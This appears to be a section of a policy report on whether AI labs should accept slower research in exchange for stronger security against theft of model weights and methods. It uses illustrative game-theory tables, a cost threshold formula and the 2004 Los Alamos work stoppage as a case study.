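Anthropic has also had security failures. In late October 2026, Cathedral Systems said that it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contact details and basic user account records. Like the breaches at OpenAI, this is evidence of a weakness, but not of why the weakness existed.

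Anthropic's hardening effort in April 2026 is more useful for judging motives, because it began before that summer's incidents forced labs to act. Anthropic competes directly with OpenAI. If it put security ahead of research, as it says, competition did not prevent a lab's leaders from slowing down, as DePue's statement implies.

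## Whether slower research is a price worth paying

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argues that a lab that puts speed ahead of security may benefit itself at its country's expense. His example is security measures that slow research by 10 percent. A lab that adopted them alone could fall behind its rivals. If every American lab adopted them, none would fall behind another, and the United States would keep most of its lead over China instead of losing it to theft.

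The 10 percent is an illustration. Aschenbrenner cited no measurement for it and did not tie it to any particular set of measures.

### Two labs and one national lead

To see why labs might refuse a trade that benefits the country, take two American labs that are level with each other and 12 months ahead of China. Strict security would slow a lab by 10 percent for the next 24 months, which sets it back 2.4 months. It would also cut the chance of China robbing that lab from 50 to 10 percent. A theft from either lab ends the country's lead. (All of these numbers are invented.)

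| | Lab B keeps light security | Lab B adopts strict security |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A keeps light security** | Labs level; country's expected lead 3 months | A is 2.4 months ahead of B; country's expected lead 5.4 months |
| **Lab A adopts strict security** | A is 2.4 months behind B; country's expected lead 5.4 months | Labs level; country's expected lead 7.8 months |

The country's expected lead is the chance that neither lab loses its secrets, multiplied by the lead that the faster lab still has. Whatever the other lab does, each lab ends up 2.4 months better off against it by keeping light security. If each lab cares only about beating the other, both keep light security and the country's expected lead is 3 months instead of 7.8. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

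Real labs also have their own reasons to avoid theft, but these may be weak. Brundage pointed out that the public might never hear about a hack. The hack could then harm users and national security without hurting the company's finances or reputation.

In the table, one lab acting alone still helps the country because the thief tries to steal from both labs. But a thief who needs only one lab's secrets would choose the easier target, so Lab A would fall 2.4 months behind while adding almost nothing to the national lead.

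### When the protection is worth the delay

The same reasoning gives a rough test of whether a country gains from tighter security. Let *L* be its lead in months, *s* the share by which security slows research, and *T* the number of months the slowdown lasts. Let *p*₀ be the chance of theft without the extra security and *p*₁ the chance with it. If a theft wipes out the lead, security pays when:

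(1 − *p*₁)(*L* − *sT*) > (1 − *p*₀)*L*

If a lab has a 12-month lead and security slows its research by 10 percent for 24 months, the lead shrinks to 9.6 months. If there is still a 10 percent chance of theft, and theft would erase the lead, the expected lead is 0.9 × 9.6, or about 8.6 months. Security is then worthwhile if the chance of theft without it is above 28 percent. If security slows research by 50 percent, the lead is gone after 24 months, so security is not worthwhile however likely theft is.

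This table gives the chance of theft above which security is worth the slower research, for other leads and slowdowns. The 24 months and the remaining 10 percent risk are unchanged.

| Lead at the start | 5% slowdown | 10% slowdown | 20% slowdown | 50% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 82% | Never pays | Never pays |
| 6 months | 28% | 46% | 82% | Never pays |
| 12 months | 19% | 28% | 46% | Never pays |
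| 24 months | 15% | 19% | 28% | 55% |

A lab that slows down by 10 percent can lose much more than 10 percent of its lead. In this example, a 12-month lead shrinks by a fifth, and a 3-month lead shrinks to less than three weeks. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets, and a 10 percent slowdown would seem small against a lead that long. Brundage, writing after DeepSeek's rise in early 2025, thought that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models, though he thought the American companies led DeepSeek by more than some commentators believed.

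The 10 percent chance of theft with security in place is probably too optimistic for a private company facing a determined state. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. Reducing the chance to single digits would more or less require a government project. If private security reduced the chance only to 50 percent, a lab with a 12-month lead and a 10 percent slowdown would gain only if the chance without security were above 60 percent.

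The slowdown also depends on how much risk of theft remains, so an estimate shouldn't assume that both will be low. The measures Aschenbrenner wanted against top-priority state attacks, such as approval for every run of code, would probably slow research by much more than 10 percent. Milder measures might keep the slowdown to 10 percent but leave a greater chance of theft.

The test also leaves out several things that could change the answer. For example, a theft may not wipe out the whole lead, because a thief with one model's weights still has to develop the next model. If a theft erased only half the lead, the threshold in the main example would rise from 28 to 48 percent.

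However, the test leaves out every harm from theft except the lost lead. Aschenbrenner warned that Russia, Iran and North Korea could steal models too, and that terrorists could use stolen ones. A country might want to prevent that even if it stayed well ahead.

The test also treats every month of lead as equally valuable. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making very powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. He gave the example of spending an extra six months on alignment research. If a country needs those six months, it can lose 2.4 months from a 12-month lead and still have enough time, but losing them from an 8-month lead would leave it with only 5.6 months.

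The biggest unknown is the chance of theft. A lab can measure how long approvals take and how many chips sit idle, but it may never find out that someone has copied its weights.

### How much slowdown a company can bear

Brundage also thought security was worth some delay, but he was more worried about how much disruption companies would accept. He wrote that a company would find a measure "simply untenable" if it slowed research or products by, say, 50 percent, or annoyed researchers so much that they all left for a competitor. Most measures have a much smaller effect, but adopting them all at once would be very disruptive. Companies therefore tighten security gradually and do as much as they think they can manage. He expected this to be too little to stop the most capable states.

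Losing staff over strict access rules could do more damage than the slowdown itself. When researchers leave for a rival, the lab loses their work and the rival gains it, along with any methods they remember, so the rules could end up spreading some of the secrets they were meant to protect.

Aschenbrenner wanted extreme vetting and security clearances for research staff. Brundage thought requiring clearances for everyone at the American frontier labs was unworkable, because many people the labs depend on are not US citizens. He called the harm from some extreme measures "potentially infinite", since they could destroy the advantage they were meant to protect. In the formula, this happens when *sT* is as large as *L*. A lab could limit the damage by requiring clearances only for the few people who can copy weights, but this would do little to protect its methods.

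Brundage proposed focusing on the weights of the most capable models, which he thought labs could realistically protect. He thought protecting most algorithmic secrets would be too burdensome. He argued that secrets are useful only to someone with computing hardware, and that most of that hardware runs finished models, so it would still matter who had the best weights even if secrets leaked. He also expected that distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one, would sometimes not be enough, so some attackers would still want the weights.

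An invented example shows when his approach would be better than protecting everything. A lab with a 12-month lead faces a 40 percent chance of losing its weights and a separate 40 percent chance of losing its methods, and either theft would end the lead. With no extra security, its expected lead is 4.3 months. Protecting only the weights cuts the risk of losing them to 10 percent and slows research by 2 percent for 24 months, which raises the expected lead to 6.2 months. Also halving the risk to its methods would raise the expected lead further only if the total slowdown stayed below 14 percent.

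Aschenbrenner would object to treating the two thefts as equally damaging. He estimated that stolen methods could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He compared this with US limits on chip exports, which he thought perhaps tripled Chinese labs' computing costs and cost American investors hundreds of billions of dollars. He argued that if the government accepts that cost to slow China down, it makes little sense to let the labs leak methods worth just as much.

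He also gave a case in which keeping one result secret may have mattered a great deal. In 1940, the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite looked suitable for a nuclear reactor, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. The German physicist Walther Bothe then made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite would not work. Without Fermi's numbers to correct the error, the German project pursued heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner said this doomed the German bomb, which is probably too strong, since the project also had far less money and support than the American one. But withholding the result did the Americans very little harm. A lab could protect a few important findings in the same way, without compartmentalizing all its research, if it could recognize them early enough.

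### What one lab can do alone

In February 2026, Anthropic cited the collective-action problem as a reason for rewriting its safety policy. The original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The new version dropped that commitment. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

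Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to add safeguards while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the industry, Anthropic says that protecting the weights of AI that could greatly speed up research would probably require security roughly at RAND's SL4. In its own plan, Anthropic promises ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of its AI development, but does not commit to reaching SL4 on its own.

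Some of Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at the frontier have good safeguards, it will delay as needed to match them. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

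The argument is stronger against a long pause than against modest security measures. In a post announcing the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had implemented its ASL-3 safeguards on its own and "at reasonable costs". It expected difficulty at higher levels, where some safeguards might be impossible without collective action.

Any lab can use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will move first. The argument also suits a company that wants to keep building models. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by promising to act when others do, but it acknowledged that it would often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for acting had been met. It was later more willing to act alone than the policy might suggest, since it put its hardening effort in April ahead of research.

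### If slower progress is itself a benefit

Some people at the labs think AI is advancing too fast, and they may consider a delay worthwhile in itself, though this report has so far treated lost research time as a drawback. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

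Someone who shares these worries could accept a much larger slowdown. If a lab adds no security and faces a 50 percent chance of theft, a 12-month lead is worth 6 months on average. Slowing research by 50 percent for 24 months uses up the whole lead but delays the research by 12 months. Someone who values a month of delay more than half as much as a month of lead would choose the slowdown.

But this works only if the labs slow down together. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals carry on, and the world's most advanced model may arrive almost as soon as it would have otherwise. Security is also a clumsy way to slow AI down, because it delays safety research too, possibly more than it delays the rest of AI research. A government that wanted slower progress could limit the size of training runs and leave researchers free to study existing models.

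Preventing theft has one advantage for anyone who wants slower progress. A stolen model lets the thief skip months or years of work, so good security also slows down the labs that are behind. A pause would not slow those labs unless they paused too.

The US government has rejected a pause in AI development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America can't pause because China won't, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters", Axios reported. His argument applies less clearly to restrictions on access to model weights, which slow American labs but also make it harder for China to catch up by stealing the weights.

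### Tightening early or all at once

Aschenbrenner also argued that tightening security early would slow research less in the long run. He expected the US government to demand a crackdown eventually, perhaps just before the arrival of AI far more capable than people. Labs that had prepared could adapt gradually, while the rest would have to introduce extreme measures without preparation, at the time when delays mattered most.

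The 2004 work stoppage at Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of three US nuclear weapons laboratories, is an example of a sudden crackdown. According to *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by the US Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office, staff reported two classified computer disks missing in July 2004, and a week later a laser accident partially blinded a student. On 16 July, the director suspended all work except activities that the laboratory and its government overseers designated as critical.

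The laboratory sorted its 384 activities by risk and restarted the safest first.

| Risk | Activities | Examples | All approved to resume by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | 18 August 2004 |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | 16 December 2004 |
| High | 18 | Work with nuclear materials or classified disks | 27 May 2005 |

Most activities resumed within five weeks, but returning everything to normal took more than ten months. Some critical work, including explosive tests, continued throughout under special supervision.

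The laboratory put the cost at $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees it, calculated an upper limit of $370 million. These figures are about 6 and 18.5 percent of the roughly $2 billion a year it cost to run the laboratory. Both consist mainly of the pay and other expenses of people whose normal work had stopped, so neither measures lost research.

GAO concluded that neither the laboratory's estimate nor NNSA's was accurate, because the laboratory had not recorded how much time its staff spent on the stoppage. Managers estimated what share of their unit's work was at each level of risk, and the laboratory counted that share as lost until the work resumed. It left out most support services, and including them would have raised its total to about $155 million. NNSA counted a whole unit as stopped until its last activity resumed, even if most of its staff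 were already back at work.

The two methods gave very different costs even for a single unit. In GAO's example, a unit with daily labour costs of $10,000 does 40 percent low-risk, 50 percent moderate-risk and 10 percent high-risk work. Once only the high-risk work was still suspended, the cost was $1,000 a day by the laboratory's method and $10,000 by NNSA's. The laboratory said reconstructing the actual hours for only part of the stoppage would take 16,000 hours of staff time and cost $1.6 million. GAO recommended setting up separate accounting codes for future stoppages. To know how much its security costs, an AI lab would need to do the same before it tightens the rules.

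The stoppage did less lasting damage to research than one might expect from its length. Some scientists wrote papers or caught up on low-risk work while they waited. Managers said almost all their programmes had recovered by the end of September 2005. The nuclear weapons programme had moved only one major delivery date, but it had also cut some tests and left less time to analyse others. Elsewhere, the stoppage caused a delay of as much as 18 months to a demonstration for a plant to convert plutonium from old weapons, and outside researchers lost at least 135 days' use of the laboratory's powerful magnets.

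The two missing disks had never existed. Staff had created inventory numbers for them by mistake and then falsified records to hide the error. The stoppage did uncover more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, but it did not end the laboratory's security problems. In 2006 a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008).

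Los Alamos also provides some evidence for gradual tightening. In late 2003, after reports of missing disks, the laboratory began moving information onto secure networks and destroying the disks and drives it no longer needed. This cut its collection from more than 80,000 items to about 35,000 without a laboratory-wide stoppage. During the later stoppage, it removed another 15,000 and put the rest in 20 guarded libraries.

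That July, the Energy Department also stopped work at its other sites, but only work with the most sensitive classified disks and drives. Almost all of the sites had resumed within six weeks, and they reported a combined cost of $13.2 million. That is about a ninth of what Los Alamos estimated for itself, though the other sites used different methods to estimate costs and did not face the same safety review.

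None of this proves that gradual tightening would have disrupted research less, because there is no gradual version to compare. The local NNSA manager had discussed a series of smaller stoppages with the laboratory beforehand, but they reached no agreement. The crackdown dealt with dangerous experiments as well as secrecy, so it is a poor guide to how long an AI lab would need.

Tightening security gradually slows research for longer than making the change all at once. If a lab needs strict security in three years and accepts a 5 percent slowdown from today, it loses 1.8 months of research. It would lose less by waiting if it could then make the change with a halt of under 1.8 months. Most activities at Los Alamos were halted for less time than that, but the most sensitive were not. A lab that waits also leaves its models exposed for three years and risks having to halt research when that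 would do the most harm.

Labs can avoid much of this trade-off by starting with preparations that barely affect researchers. Yonatan Cale's *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post for chief information security officers, lists three kinds of such preparations for a lab that may one day need an isolated network.

- Do slow work in advance but leave out the step that hurts productivity. For example, the lab could install extra network cables in its building and not use them yet.
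- Find out what an isolated network would disrupt. With employees' consent, the lab could record which websites they use for work and look for replacements, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. It could also buy some staff a separate computer for personal use and see if they like it.
- Test new tools before anyone has to use them. The lab could build a simple, secure way to access model weights, let researchers try it and improve it when they complain. Meanwhile, they could go back to their usual method.

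The third kind probably saves the most research, because a badly designed tool slows people down every day. Cale argued that if the lab waits for an emergency, it will have to force its engineers to use whatever it can build quickly. His examples are only suggestions, and he didn't estimate how much time they would save. They also provide little protection until the lab switches them on, because a thief who takes over a researcher's account can reach the weights the old way for as long as researchers can.

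### Sharing the cost

Labs could also reduce the slowdown by building security tools together. A company that pays for a better tool gets only part of the benefit, so Brundage argued that governments should fund some of this work, as they fund other research. He noted that countries with advanced nuclear security already help others protect their weapons, because almost nobody benefits when a bomb is stolen.

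He suggested two priorities. The first was confidential computing that works with full-sized models, which governments could encourage with research money, tax credits and purchasing rules. The second was free, well-documented software that lets a lab's employees use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. Labs could adapt worked examples for common types of model and chip instead of each starting from scratch.

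As an illustration, if building such a system took 100 engineer-years, five labs that each built their own would need 500 in total. Building it once and adapting it for each lab, at 20 engineer-years per lab, would take 200. The saving would be smaller if the labs' systems had less in common, and Brundage himself warned against overestimating the similarities. An attacker who found a flaw in the shared software might also get into every lab that used it.

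Some of this work has begun. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the SL5 Task Force has about 50 people, including decision-makers from labs, data centre operators, chip suppliers and government representatives, and plans to build prototypes where existing technology falls short. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a larger national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

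Shared tools make strict security less of a burden, but a lab can still gain by refusing to use them. Common rules could remove that advantage. In the two-lab example, a rule that bound both labs would keep them level and raise the country's expected lead from 3 to 7.8 months. Researchers who disliked the restrictions would also have fewer other places to work, at least within the country.

Such a rule would need inspections and penalties strong enough to deter cheating, because a lab that secretly kept light security would still gain 2.4 months on its rival. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for outside bodies to judge every relevant developer's case for its own safety, with national rules that match across countries. Anthropic also says in its policy that developers under a credible common regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights, which could make some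 of the most expensive security unnecessary.

The companies may not support such rules once legislators propose them. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits, Axios reported.

Domestic rules would also leave foreign labs free to work at full speed. The United States would still give up 2.4 months of its lead in the example, and would gain overall only if the rules prevented enough theft. A badly designed rule could force every lab to adopt a measure that slows research and stops few thieves. Legislators could lower that risk by specifying which attackers labs must be able to stop and letting each lab choose the least disruptive way to do so.
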